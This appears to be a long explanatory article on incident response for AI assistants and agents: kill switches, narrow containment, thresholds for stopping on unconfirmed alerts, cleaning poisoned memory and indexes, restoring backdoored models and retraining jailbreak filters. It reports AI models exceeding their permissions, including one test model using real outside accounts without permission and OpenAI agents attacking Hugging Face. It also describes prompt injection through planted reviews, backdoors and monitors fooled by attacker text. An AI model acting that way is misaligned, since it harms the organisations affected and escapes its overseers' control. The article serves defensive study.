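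Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that needs human approval and a control that breaks repetitive loops. He recommends making such controls *fail closed*, so that the agent stops if it can't reach the service that holds the switch. An attacker then can't keep the agent running by knocking that service out. But every ordinary fault in the switch also takes the agent offline, so the switch has to be at least as reliable as the agent.

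### Released weights

None of these actions works on a model whose weights other people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the publisher, and can make more copies. The publisher can delete the original, ask hosting sites to remove theirs and release a corrected version, but the downloaded copies will keep working. Withdrawing the licence affects only people who choose to comply with it. A jailbreak found in the released version will still work on that version years later.

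The provider of a hosted model can withdraw a version for everyone within minutes because each request goes to the provider's machines. A company that releases a model's weights gives up this option permanently. It can only slow the spread of new copies, so a fast response helps most in the first hours, before many people have downloaded the weights.

This also limits what a legal requirement for a "kill switch" could achieve. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* (2026). A developer that has released a model's weights could halt only the copies it runs itself. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government rejected a kill-switch amendment because people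 could still build or misuse models elsewhere. That is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but it doesn't apply to the retailer, which only has to stop its own assistant.

A downloaded model's one advantage in an emergency is that nobody can withdraw it, so the retailer can use it as a fallback when the hosted model is the problem.

### Keeping the evidence without delaying the stop

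CoSAI wants teams to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the search index's state and the model's weights. During the leak of 600 records a minute, spending ten minutes on copying first would expose another 6,000 records. CoSAI also asks teams to contain the attack without destroying evidence, which is a better rule to follow under time pressure.

Most of the narrow actions, such as setting a rate limit, blocking an account, disabling a tool or revoking a key, leave the logs, memory and documents unchanged. The team can therefore take one immediately, copy what it needs once the harm has stopped, and only then reset the memory or rebuild machines.

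Containment actions can be designed to preserve evidence they would otherwise destroy. The retailer can reset the assistant's memory by connecting the assistant to an empty store and locking the old one against changes. It can hide a suspicious review from the search step instead of deleting it. If an attacker has broken into a machine, disconnecting it from the network is better than switching it off, because switching it off erases its working memory, which may include the attacker's tools and keys.

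Responders rarely need to copy the model's weights in a hurry. If the retailer runs the model itself, it can check the weights by comparing their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, with the hash of the approved version. If the provider hosts the model, the retailer can only note the version name and ask the provider to keep that version. Logs should go continuously to storage that the assistant's credentials can't alter, so nobody has to save them during the incident.

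### When to act before anyone has confirmed the attack

A team that stops the assistant on an unconfirmed alert risks a false stop, but waiting for confirmation lets a real attack continue. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true, *C* the cost of a false stop, *r* the damage rate in dollars a minute and *W* the minutes until confirmation.

Stopping now wastes *C* if there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting allows *rW* of extra damage if there is an attack, so its expected cost is p × rW. If the attack is real, the team will stop the assistant either way, so the cost of a justified stop cancels out. Stopping now is cheaper when:

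```
p × rW > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + rW)
```

Suppose a false stop costs the retailer $4,000 and the attack does $500 of damage a minute, or about 83 cents per leaked record. If confirmation takes 30 minutes, waiting risks $15,000, and the threshold is 4,000 / 19,000, or 21%. If it takes five minutes, waiting risks $2,500, and the threshold rises to 62%. A team that can check alerts quickly can therefore require more certainty before it acts.

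The threshold also depends on the action. A narrow action costs less when the alert is false, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it. If an action stops only part of the damage, *r* should include only that part. The costs in this table are again invented, and the wait is 30 minutes.

| Action | Cost of a false stop | Damage it stops | Threshold | Threshold with the rate limit already on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
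| Cut lookups from 600 to 60 a minute | $50 | 90% | 0.4% | |
| Disable lookups | $400 | 100% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Take the assistant offline | $4,000 | 100% | 21% | 73% |

As described earlier, only about 9% of a good detector's alerts were real. An alert with that probability of being real would justify disabling lookups for half an hour, but not taking the assistant offline. A second check that raised the probability to 90% would justify either action.

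The last column shows why it helps to start small. With the rate limit on, the attack does only $50 of damage a minute, so the team can wait for much better evidence before doing anything drastic.

The cost of a false stop may depend on the wait. If staff can switch the assistant back on as soon as they clear the alert, a five-minute false stop costs much less than a 30-minute one. Suppose the $4,000 is $133 for each minute offline. Then *W* cancels out, and the threshold is 133 / (133 + 500), or 21%, however long confirmation takes. The 62% figure applies only when the cost is fixed, for example because every restart takes an hour of testing. The retailer should find out which case is closer to its own before putting either number in a playbook.

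### What the rule leaves out

An attacker can provoke false stops. If known hostile wording in the chat box takes the assistant offline, a rival can type it on the busiest shopping day of the year at no cost. Ten such stops would cost the retailer $40,000, and the team might respond by raising its threshold just before a real attack. The attacker may even want a stop, if the fallback has weaker checks on refunds. One defence is to let suspicious text trigger only actions against the account that sent it. Broader automatic actions should require a signal that an attacker can't easily fake, such as a successful lookup of the wrong customer's record.

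The rule also applies to each alert separately. If a thousand alerts a day each disabled lookups for 30 minutes, the stops would add up to 500 hours a day, and the tool would almost never be on, even though each stop might pass the test individually. An action that affects only one session doesn't have this problem.

The damage rate may not stay constant, so the formula overstates the benefit of stopping a theft that has already finished and understates the benefit of stopping harm that keeps doubling. The estimate of *r* can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If *r* is ten times higher, at $5,000 a minute, the 30-minute threshold for taking the assistant offline falls from 21% to under 3%.

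Waiting sometimes lets the team choose a narrower response. After five minutes of checking, for example, the team may know that one review is responsible and can quarantine it instead of taking everything offline. The formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the team would eventually take the same action anyway, so it overstates the case for a broad stop when a narrow one is about to become possible.

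### Stopping only the affected part

The AI Safety Institute builds its approach, the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), around this choice between broad and narrow stops. It rates an AI system on two properties. *Observability* is how well the organisation can see what the system is doing and why. *Controllability* is how precisely the organisation can limit the effects of the system's behaviour. Together they give four situations:

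| | Cannot control | Can control |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot observe** | Unmanaged, the most dangerous case | The organisation can stop the system but doesn't know which part to stop |
| **Can observe** | The organisation can see the problem but not intervene | The organisation can contain the problem quickly and locally |

The institute warns that an organisation that can't determine how far an incident has spread may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". It attributes this partly to how closely an AI system's model, data and outside services depend on one another. In conventional software, responders can isolate a server, an account or an application knowing roughly what each one does, but in an AI system they may stop too much or too little.

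Its remedy is to let operators stop the smallest useful parts of a system separately. For an assistant that retrieves documents, these parts are the search conditions, the document sources and the outside services it queries. For an agent, they include calls to other services, individual modules and writes to memory. In one of the institute's invented scenarios, an attacker hides an instruction in a call centre's list of frequently asked questions, and the assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. A company that has prepared for this switches to a backup list and keeps answering calls, while an unprepared one suspends its use of AI.

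Finding the smallest part to disable takes time, though, so it is often better to disable more at first and narrow the stop later. If the retailer takes 20 minutes to trace its leak to one review, the assistant leaks 12,000 records in the meantime. Disabling lookups immediately and restoring them when the team has found the review would prevent nearly all of that.

The institute eventually wants software to do the tracing. Its proposed "AI as an Incident Judge" would infer which component had caused an incident, choose the smallest sufficient response and learn from the result. A register would list the approved containment measures available to the software. The scenarios illustrate the plan but provide no evidence that it works. An AI judge that reads logs and documents would also read any text the attacker had put in them, which could mislead it.

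### Should containment be automatic?

The argument for automatic containment is that people are too slow. In an August 2026 column for SC Media, David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, writes that "Defense has to run at the same speed as the attack". The retailer's leak supports this better than his own example, the intrusion at Hugging Face, where a person paged on Saturday could have stopped most of the theft. If the retailer's alert is correct, another 18,000 records leak during a 30-minute response, compared with 50 if software disables lookups within five seconds.

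People can sometimes respond quickly. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute noticed that a model it was testing had used real outside accounts and services without permission. According to OpenAI, the model's developer, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That was probably fast enough, because the server the model had set up never worked. The same response time would let the retailer's assistant leak 36,000 records.

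One argument for requiring human approval is that mistaken containment can do harm. Smith argues that a broad shutdown can do more harm than the incident it ends, and prefers revoking access to specific systems. IT Brew notes that other services may depend on the model. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* (2026), the security company Check Point says people will look for ways around a safeguard that keeps interrupting their work. If they do, each false stop makes the next real attack harder to contain. Automation may also give the attacker a new target, because a defensive agent that reads emails and logs can itself be manipulated through prompt injection.

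Check Point wants an automatic stop when an outsider has hijacked an agent, because no person can react in time. It considers it much more common for an agent to go too far in pursuing its own task, such as by deleting files or using a forbidden tool. For that problem, it instead proposes "steering", which compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative. In Check Point's own laboratory tests, steering prevented attacks about as well as simple blocking did, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without a safeguard. Check Point sells security products, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests independently.

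Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, takes a middle position in an interview with IT-Online, tying the software's authority to the consequences of its actions. It can gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval, because these steps affect little and staff can easily undo them. Its authority should narrow as actions become harder to reverse, affect more systems or change who has access to what. Some actions should need approval, and the software should be unable to take others at all. He wants permissions to enforce these limits, rather than instructions in a prompt, which the software will probably follow but might not.

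This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but the tolerable rate of false positives depends on the action. Slankamenac suggests that companies might accept them in 1% or 2% of automatic actions. That is far too strict for an action that does little harm when taken by mistake. By the threshold rule, disabling lookups can be worthwhile even if more than 90% of the stops are false, provided the stops are rare enough to leave the tool usable. For an irreversible action, such as deleting customers' data, even 1% may be too many.

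Even a fully reversible shutdown can do harm, because customers who need help during it go without. The retailer might let software block sessions and disable lookups automatically, but require a person to order the whole assistant offline. It could also let an automatic stop expire after 15 minutes unless somebody extends it. That limits the harm from a false alarm, but it would let a real leak resume if the person on duty missed the alert, so it suits attacks that win undeserved refunds better than attacks that leak records.

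Partial measures can reduce the conflict between acting quickly and waiting for approval. In a webcast that SC Media summarised in June 2026, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, recommends reducing a user's privileges or asking for extra authentication while analysts investigate. Both interrupt less work than disabling the account. Extra authentication would help the retailer against someone using a stolen customer account, but not against a planted review, because the customer who triggers that attack is genuine and would pass the check.

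### The AIR experiments

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026; International Conference on Machine Learning) tested automatic response inside the agent. AIR stands for Agent Incident Response, and it uses rules written mostly in plain English. Each rule has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident, and a remedy. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. It checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder and, if so, tells the agent to delete the copy and confirm that no others remain.

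The agent works in steps, and AIR acts after each one:

1. The agent plans an action and carries it out with a tool.
2. AIR finds the rules whose trigger matches that tool.
3. The agent judges whether an incident has occurred, using the current state of its environment and its recent history.
4. If it has, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task.
5. The agent writes a new *guardrail rule*, which AIR uses to block similar plans in later tasks before the agent acts on them.

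Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 in three types of agent. The code agent wrote and ran programs, and its risky tasks included copying sensitive files and opening a hidden connection for an attacker. The embodied agent controlled a simulated household robot that could pour coffee over a television, for example. The computer-use agent operated a web browser and encountered phishing emails and fraudulent pages. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the risk descriptions in each benchmark, and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked.

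The percentages here include only tasks that led to an incident, since many risky tasks never did because the agent refused or failed. The totals are the sums of the paper's results for each category.

| | Code | Embodied | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Remedied | 122 of 122 where a remedy applied | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
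| Effective guardrail written | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |
| Average time to check | 6.9 s | 8.6 s | 11.7 s |
| Average time to respond | 10.5 s | 22.2 s | 25.9 s |
| Average time to write the guardrail | 49 s | 94 s | 36 s |
| False alarms on safe tasks | Not tested | 0 of 50 | 0 of 35 |
| Extra time on safe tasks | Not tested | 44% | 40% |

Checking and responding together took 17 to 38 seconds, far faster than any on-call team. The agent waits while AIR checks its last step, so it does no new harm in the meantime. How much damage one step can do matters more than speed. If each lookup returns one record, AIR might limit the retailer's leak to a single record, but if one call can export the whole customer table, AIR would detect the export only after it had finished.

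The code agent's results show this limit. In 18 of the 25 categories, no remedy applied, usually because nobody could reverse the harm. For example, AIR detected all 25 cases in which the agent posted sensitive files online, but couldn't get the files back. These 18 categories contained 445 of the 567 incidents (78%), and for those AIR could only help prevent future incidents.

AIR's guardrails seemed to prevent repeat incidents. When Xiao and colleagues ran the same 100 code tasks three times and let AIR add guardrails between rounds, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0. They fell from 67 to 5 to 2 for the embodied agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 computer-use tasks. Preventing incidents is easier on repeated tasks than on new ones, and the experiment didn't measure how many harmless plans the new guardrails would block.

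Another comparison supports writing the response down in advance. When the rules left out remedies, the agent had to work out how to contain the harm itself. The success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the embodied agent and from 98% to 77% for the computer-use agent, and responses took about 30% longer. Rules written by GPT-5 worked fairly well, detecting 85% to 96% of incidents depending on the type of agent. Some were too narrow, such as a rule about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other dangerous objects. Others included remedies that nobody could carry out, such as restoring a deleted file.

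The absence of false alarms in 50 tasks is weak evidence, because the true rate could still be about 6%. At a service with a million harmless sessions a day, even a 1% rate would interrupt 10,000 of them. In the computer-use test, the agent failed 27 of the 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, so it may never have reached the steps where a false alarm was likely. The code agent, for which detection was hardest to judge, was not tested for false alarms. Xiao and colleagues attribute some of its missed detections to the agent never writing the intended bug, but their definition counts those tasks as incidents.

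The tests also didn't include attackers who knew about AIR and adapted to it. This matters because the agent that caused the incident also decides whether one has occurred, so a hostile instruction that takes over the agent could also make it report that everything is fine. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the check on a separate, smaller model to save time. That might also make it harder for one injection to defeat both the agent and the check, although the smaller model would still have to read some of the attacker's text.

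## Removing the cause and restoring service

The retailer's leak stopped at 10:20 on Monday, but the team did not remove the cause until Wednesday or restore normal service until Friday. Until Wednesday, the hostile instruction remained in a review, a stored note or a piece of installed software. If the team had switched record lookups back on before finding it, the leak could have restarted at 600 records a minute.

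### What survives containment

The remaining work depends on where the attacker left something. Restarting the assistant clears only the session. That usually removes an instruction typed into the chat, but a poisoned document stays in the search index and a poisoned note stays in memory. In Dehghantanha's classification, abused access to a cloud service lasts as long as the token behind it, and a malicious software package can come back through the update channel. Some hostile prompts also copy themselves by getting the assistant to write the instruction into new text that a later session will read.

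A day without incidents after containment is weak evidence that the cause is gone. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and identified 284 distinct attacks. In 31 of the 34 attacks on memory or retrieved documents, the planted material took effect only when the agent later retrieved or recalled it. All 19 backdoors, which are hidden behaviours built into a system, needed a trigger to take effect, though this is part of the review's definition of a backdoor. If the retailer sees nothing odd on Tuesday, it may be because nobody has yet asked the question that makes the system retrieve the planted note.

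Researchers have paid little attention to this stage. The same review sorted 452 published safeguards by purpose:

| Type of safeguard | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Checking where a tool came from | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Scanning for injected instructions | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limiting an agent's permissions | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Cleaning a poisoned memory | 14 | 3.1% |
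| Recovery | Revoking credentials, notifying downstream users | 2 | 0.4% |

The exact split is uncertain because two coders working separately agreed on the type for only 69% of the safeguards that both had recorded. But even if the true number of corrective and recovery measures were three times as high, they would make up only about a tenth of the total. The counts describe the literature up to July 2026, not what companies do, and restoring a backup is routine work that seldom leads to a paper. Even so, a team looking for a tested way to clean an agent's memory will find few options. The sources link safeguards to attacks in 660 pairs but report tests for only 278 of those pairs, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32.

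### Removing each cause

The durations in this table are rough estimates for a company with good logs and backups.

| Cause | Main steps | Duration | Sign that something was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jailbreak | Collect examples, generate variants, retrain the filter, test it | A day to two weeks | Reworded versions still work |
| Poisoned document store | Remove the document and others from the same source, clear caches, rebuild the index | Hours to days | The same odd answer, now drawn from another document |
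| Poisoned memory | Trace every note from the same source, restore an older copy | Hours to days | A deleted note reappears |
| Backdoored model | Go back to a version from before the tampering, or retrain | Hours with a clean copy, weeks without | The trigger still works |
| Stolen credentials | Close the way in, replace every exposed key, end open sessions | Hours for one key, weeks for hundreds | A new key turns up in the attacker's hands |
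| Compromised dependency | Rebuild the machines, replace the secrets they held | Days to weeks | A rebuilt machine contacts the attacker's server |

Deleting a planted review from the website may not remove it from the assistant's reach, because the assistant searches an index that may keep its own copy. The index stores *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what each passage means. CoSAI's sample playbook calls for removing the suspicious item from the index, having a person review its labels, and then regenerating the embeddings. The computing is usually quick, but the human check can be slow. Checking 2,000 reviews from suspect accounts at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours. Restoring last month's index is faster but loses every honest review added since then.

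Memory is harder to clean because the assistant writes new notes based on old ones. It may have acted on the poisoned note and saved a summary that repeats the instruction in different words, so deleting only the original would leave the instruction in memory. The safest repair is to restore a copy of the memory from before the first hostile write, which requires a log showing when that write happened. Without that date, the retailer has to erase the whole memory. It should also clean the document store before the memory, or the assistant may read the planted review again and save the same note. CoSAI's playbook calls for retraining or resetting an agent if an attack has changed how it plans.

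Neither playbook ends with a test of whether the repair worked. CoSAI's general guidance includes such a test, with attempts to reproduce the attack, so a team that copies either playbook should add that step.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. BadAgent, a research attack covered in Truong-Le and colleagues' review, plants a backdoor through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The BadAgent paper also tested fine-tuning on clean data as a defense, and the review rated the protection as limited. Restoring an earlier version of the model is more dependable, but the team has to replace any adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and the template that formats conversations as well as the main weights, because a backdoor can be in any of them. Comparing hashes can confirm that a file matches the approved version, but the approved version may itself contain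 a backdoor.

When credentials are stolen, the team should revoke them at once to contain the attack, but it has to close the way in before issuing new ones. If the retailer issues new keys while the attacker can still read the machine that stores them, the attacker will collect those too. The team also needs a complete list of what the attacker took. Hugging Face's simple search of its logs, for example, found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

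Uninstalling a malicious package doesn't undo what it did while it was running. It may have stolen keys, created a scheduled task or added a login for the attacker, so the table calls for rebuilding the machine. Truong-Le and colleagues also describe tools that behave harmlessly during inspection and become malicious after installation. Pinning the version doesn't prevent this when the tool's code runs on somebody else's server.

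### What AI investigators miss

A responder might hand this search to an AI model, as Hugging Face did with its logs. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how thoroughly models do it. They attacked ten cloud servers, saved a copy of each disk and gave the copies to 23 models, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could set off alerts, and the rest changed files and settings without setting off any. Each model had to report what had happened and write a repair plan.

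No model found every problem and planned a fix for each one on any of the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on average, earning 79.0% of the available points for detection and 65.7% for planning. It refused to work on the server infected by a malicious software package, so its averages cover only the other nine. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection but 36.0% for planning.

The models usually began with a correct step, such as ending a malicious process or deleting a file, but tended to leave out the rest, such as replacing the leaked credentials, blocking the attacker's outbound connection or checking that normal services still ran. They were also weaker at finding the mechanisms that let an attacker return after a restart or cleanup. Their average detection score was 58.8% for these mechanisms, compared with 75.4% for malicious processes, files and network addresses. A responder who followed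 such an incomplete plan could declare the server clean while the attacker's scheduled task was still set to run.

The test doesn't show how well human responders would have done, because Wang and colleagues compared the models only with a conventional scanner, which scored 2.1% on the mechanisms for returning. The models wrote plans but did not carry them out. The servers were ordinary cloud machines rather than AI systems, so the results apply more to stolen credentials and bad dependencies than to poisoned memories. Three of the 23 models also graded the reports, but they showed little bias towards models from their own developers, and a human expert who checked a sample agreed closely with them. Scores had risen with most new releases, and the models tested already have successors, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date.

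Written procedures helped a great deal. Wang and colleagues gave some models a general investigation routine from a working response team, with no hints about the ten servers. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's average score for finding the attacker's ways back in rose from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another, probably because it stopped looking once it finished the list. People do this with checklists too, so an eradication playbook should probably end with an open search for anything not on the list.

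### Repairing a filter from a few examples

The cause of a new jailbreak is a weakness in the model that nobody may know how to remove, so the repair is often a better filter in front of the model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed making such repairs the main defence. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, so the paper suggested watching for new jailbreaks and using a few examples of each to block its whole class.

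The central technique is *proliferation*, which means generating many variants of an observed attack:

1. Responders identify a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises how it works, then writes new prompts that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things.
3. The team trains the filter on these variants together with harmless requests.
4. The team sets the filter's threshold so that it refuses no more harmless requests than before.

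Peng and colleagues tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three target models, generating 1,000 variants of each strategy. They also held back an altered version of each strategy to imitate an attacker who adapts. For example, they gave a filter requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes, then tested it on requests in Morse code.

After one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of the altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Most of this reduction depended on the variants. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average without them and about 1.3% with the full set. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less than writing more of them.

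The paper also tested a simpler repair, in which a language model writes text patterns to block. Patterns written from one example cut the success rate of similar attacks more than fifteenfold but did much worse against altered versions. A team can probably deploy a pattern within minutes, so this is a reasonable stopgap while the team retrains the filter.

All the methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues call the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for the retrained filter. The test probably understates the retrained filter's increase, because the harmless requests in both the training data and the test came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may partly have adapted to WildChat. Customers asking about late parcels write differently, so the retailer would have to measure refusals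 on its own chats.

An attacker with a 1.3% success rate can also keep trying. If 100 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 73%. Repeated attempts give the monitoring more chances to raise an alert, but this helps only if the first success does little harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid repair may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious damage. They also assume that somebody notices a successful jailbreak afterwards, because the repair can't start until then.

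### Filters that keep changing

The strongest evidence from a working product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company automated updates to its filter. Staff used to find each attack, label examples and retrain the filter, which took 40 to 90 hours. The paper also gives this as a few days to a couple of weeks, so the hours are probably working hours. The new system takes 16 to 24 hours and needs about two hours of human effort. In the two months from April 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

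Each update uses about 4,000 generated conversations, half of them harmless. When the filter has to learn about a new topic, such as requests for help with gambling, all the harmless examples are about gambling too, including some that discourage it. Otherwise, the filter could pass its tests by blocking every mention of gambling. When the attack is a new style, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, the harmless examples include ordinary requests in that style. The system also gives more weight to the kind of mistake the current filter tends to make, whether blocking too much or too little.

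These are Sangfor's own figures, and its employees helped write the paper. The process starts only once staff have confirmed a threat, so the 16 to 24 hours probably exclude detection. For harmful topics that nobody has named yet, the system must first find a cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations. An attack that produces five of these a day would take six days to reach that number, and halving the retraining time would then save at most 12 hours out of about a week.

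*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures adaptation in training updates. It reports that its filter performed best against a new jailbreak after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38. The number of updates doesn't show how long the system stays exposed. The paper also tested whether learning new attacks made the filter worse at familiar prompts. The filter's median F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 85% on those prompts after the updates. Ming and colleagues object that AdaptiveGuard updates itself only when a prompt looks unusual, so harmful requests in ordinary wording may never trigger an update.

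Attackers will also study the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues tested their repair against altered attacks that were prepared in advance and did not adapt to it, and they warn that somebody who knew the method might find a way around it. *DARWIN* (2026) tries to address this by training a filter continuously against a program that keeps developing new jailbreaks. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, which still misses one item in 20, and this figure does not measure how many harmless requests the filter refused. At Google DeepMind, improved monitors still did little against attackers who adapted to them. A provider should plan to repeat this repair many times and rerun the tests for old jailbreaks after every update.

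The guardrail rules that AIR's agents wrote after each incident apply the same idea to actions instead of text.

### How many clean tests are enough

After a repair, the team tries the attack again. Because outputs vary, the number of attempts matters as much as the result. If the attack still works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

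```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It fails for very small *n*, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Attempts, none successful | The attack's success rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the attack fails in all 300 attempts, that supports a success rate below about 1%. At 20 seconds each, the attempts take 100 minutes one after another, or ten minutes split across ten copies of the assistant.

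If one attempt in the 300 succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The team should then count every attempt since it last changed the system, rather than dismiss the success as a fluke and start a new batch of 300. At a true success rate of 1%, each batch has about a 5% chance of containing no successes, so a team that allows itself ten batches has about a 40% chance of getting at least one without a success.

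The bound also applies only to the attacks the team tried, in the proportions it tried them. Suppose the team runs ten wordings of the hostile instruction 30 times each, with no successes. The average success rate across the ten is probably below 1%, but a single wording could still work almost one time in ten, and an attacker who found it would use only that one. If the system is set to give identical answers to identical prompts, repeating one prompt 300 times counts as a single attempt.

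This kind of test is nearly useless for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The model could answer three thousand ordinary prompts normally because none of them contained the trigger. The team has to rely on the files' history instead and restore a copy that it can show the attacker never touched.

A repair that makes the assistant refuse everything would pass all of these tests. The retailer therefore also needs to test harmless requests, including some that resemble the attack, such as a customer's request to see every order on their own account. The same formula gives the bound on the rate of wrong refusals. The team also has to know how reliably it detects successful attacks. If the software that grades the answers catches only half of the leaks, 300 attempts with no detected leak support an upper bound of about 2% on the leak rate, not 1%.

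### Reopening in stages

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria and approvals for each phase and closer monitoring throughout. It leaves the criteria to the organisation. The retailer's plan might look like this:

| Stage | What is available | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy questions, answered from a clean copy of the documents | 300 clean attack attempts, few wrong refusals |
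| 2 | Order lookups for 5% of customers | 3,000 sessions without a mismatched lookup |
| 3 | Order lookups for everyone, with refunds handled by staff | A week without a mismatched lookup |
| 4 | Refunds through the assistant, with the 24-hour hold | |

Reopening to 5% of customers greatly limits the damage only if the monitoring can catch a leak quickly at low traffic. Suppose the cause is still there and each affected session leaks at the same rate as before. If a rule catches the first mismatched lookup and the response takes 30 minutes, full reopening would leak 18,000 records and the 5% stage only 900. But if the alert depends on enough suspicious activity building up, as it did when detection took 50 minutes, it would take almost 17 hours at a twentieth of the traffic. In both cases 30,000 records would leak before the alert, so including the response time, the 5% stage would reduce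 the total only from 48,000 to 30,900.

A stage can also pass without incident even though the problem isn't fixed. If the attack comes from one person's account, there is a 95% chance that the account isn't among the first 5% restored. The team should therefore run its own attacks against the live system during each stage. Poisoned memory may lie dormant for months, so the team should keep the extra monitoring for it long after the last stage.

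When deciding whether to reopen, the team weighs the risk of a second leak against the cost of staying closed. Suppose keeping lookups off costs the retailer $800 an hour, and a second leak would cost $40,000 (80 minutes at $500 a minute). If there is a 20% chance that the cause of the leak remains, reopening now has an expected loss of $8,000. An hour of testing and further repair that cut the chance to 5% would reduce the expected loss by $6,000, well worth the $800. If the next hour would only cut the chance from 5% to 4%, it would save $400, which is less than the $800 cost, so the team should reopen.

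If having the whole assistant offline costs $8,000 an hour, even the first hour of testing costs more than it saves. Narrow containment makes a careful repair affordable because the rest of the service keeps running while the team works.

A team can also reopen a system too early if it repairs one flaw but overlooks another, as OpenAI did when it restarted its tests with the rebuilt package server.

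Reopening too late is harder to notice because it causes no new incident. At $800 an hour, the two days between Wednesday's repair and Friday's return to normal service cost the retailer $38,400, almost as much as a second leak would have. Keeping every customer waiting that long made financial sense only if reopening sooner would almost certainly have led to a second leak.

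## Notifying the people who must act and meeting legal deadlines

The retailer's team could stop its leak because it controlled the assistant, the lookup tool and the database key. In many attacks, other organisations control some of the affected systems or keys. Suppose a company that sells a search plug-in stores database keys for 200 retailers, and an intruder copies them all. The company can shut the intruder out of its own machines within an hour. But the stolen keys work until each retailer replaces its own, so containing the attack also requires warning the retailers.

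A model provider that discovers an injection that abuses file uploads may have to ask deployers to switch uploads off in their own products. Other providers may face the same attack without having noticed it.

### Every response waits for the warning

A retailer that has noticed nothing can't start responding until the plug-in company warns it, so the company's delay is part of the retailer's detection time. If the company sends the warning 48 hours after the theft and the retailer needs four hours to replace its key, the intruder can read that retailer's records for 52 hours. A warning after two hours would cut this to six hours. Halving the retailer's own response time would save only two hours.

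The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. An inbox that staff check once a day delays the warning by 12 hours on average. A message urging staff to replace their keys looks like phishing, so they will want to verify it first. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) recommends that every company publish a policy with a reporting channel for security flaws, even if it doesn't invite reports, because researchers will contact it anyway. It also advises against reflexive legal threats, which discourage people from reporting in good faith.

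The sender can also lose time. In CoSAI's sample responsibility table, the legal team is accountable for external communications and the incident commander is only consulted. That suits a press statement, but a warning to replace stolen keys shouldn't wait until a lawyer is available. CoSAI also recommends pre-approved message templates, and organizations could let the commander send one immediately.

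Warnings to other providers should describe the attack method so that those providers know what to look for. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### When to send an incomplete warning

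The rule for stopping an assistant on an unconfirmed alert also applies to warnings. Suppose a false warning costs each of the 200 retailers $300 in staff time, or $60,000 in total. If the theft is real, the intruder does $20,000 of damage an hour across all of them, so waiting 12 hours to confirm it risks $240,000. The company should therefore send the warning if the theft is more than 20% likely (60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000)). If it could confirm the theft in one hour, the threshold would be 75%.

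Narrowing the list of recipients also lowers the threshold for sending a warning. If logs show that the intruder could have reached only 20 retailers' keys, a false warning costs $6,000. With the same total damage at stake, the threshold falls to about 2%.

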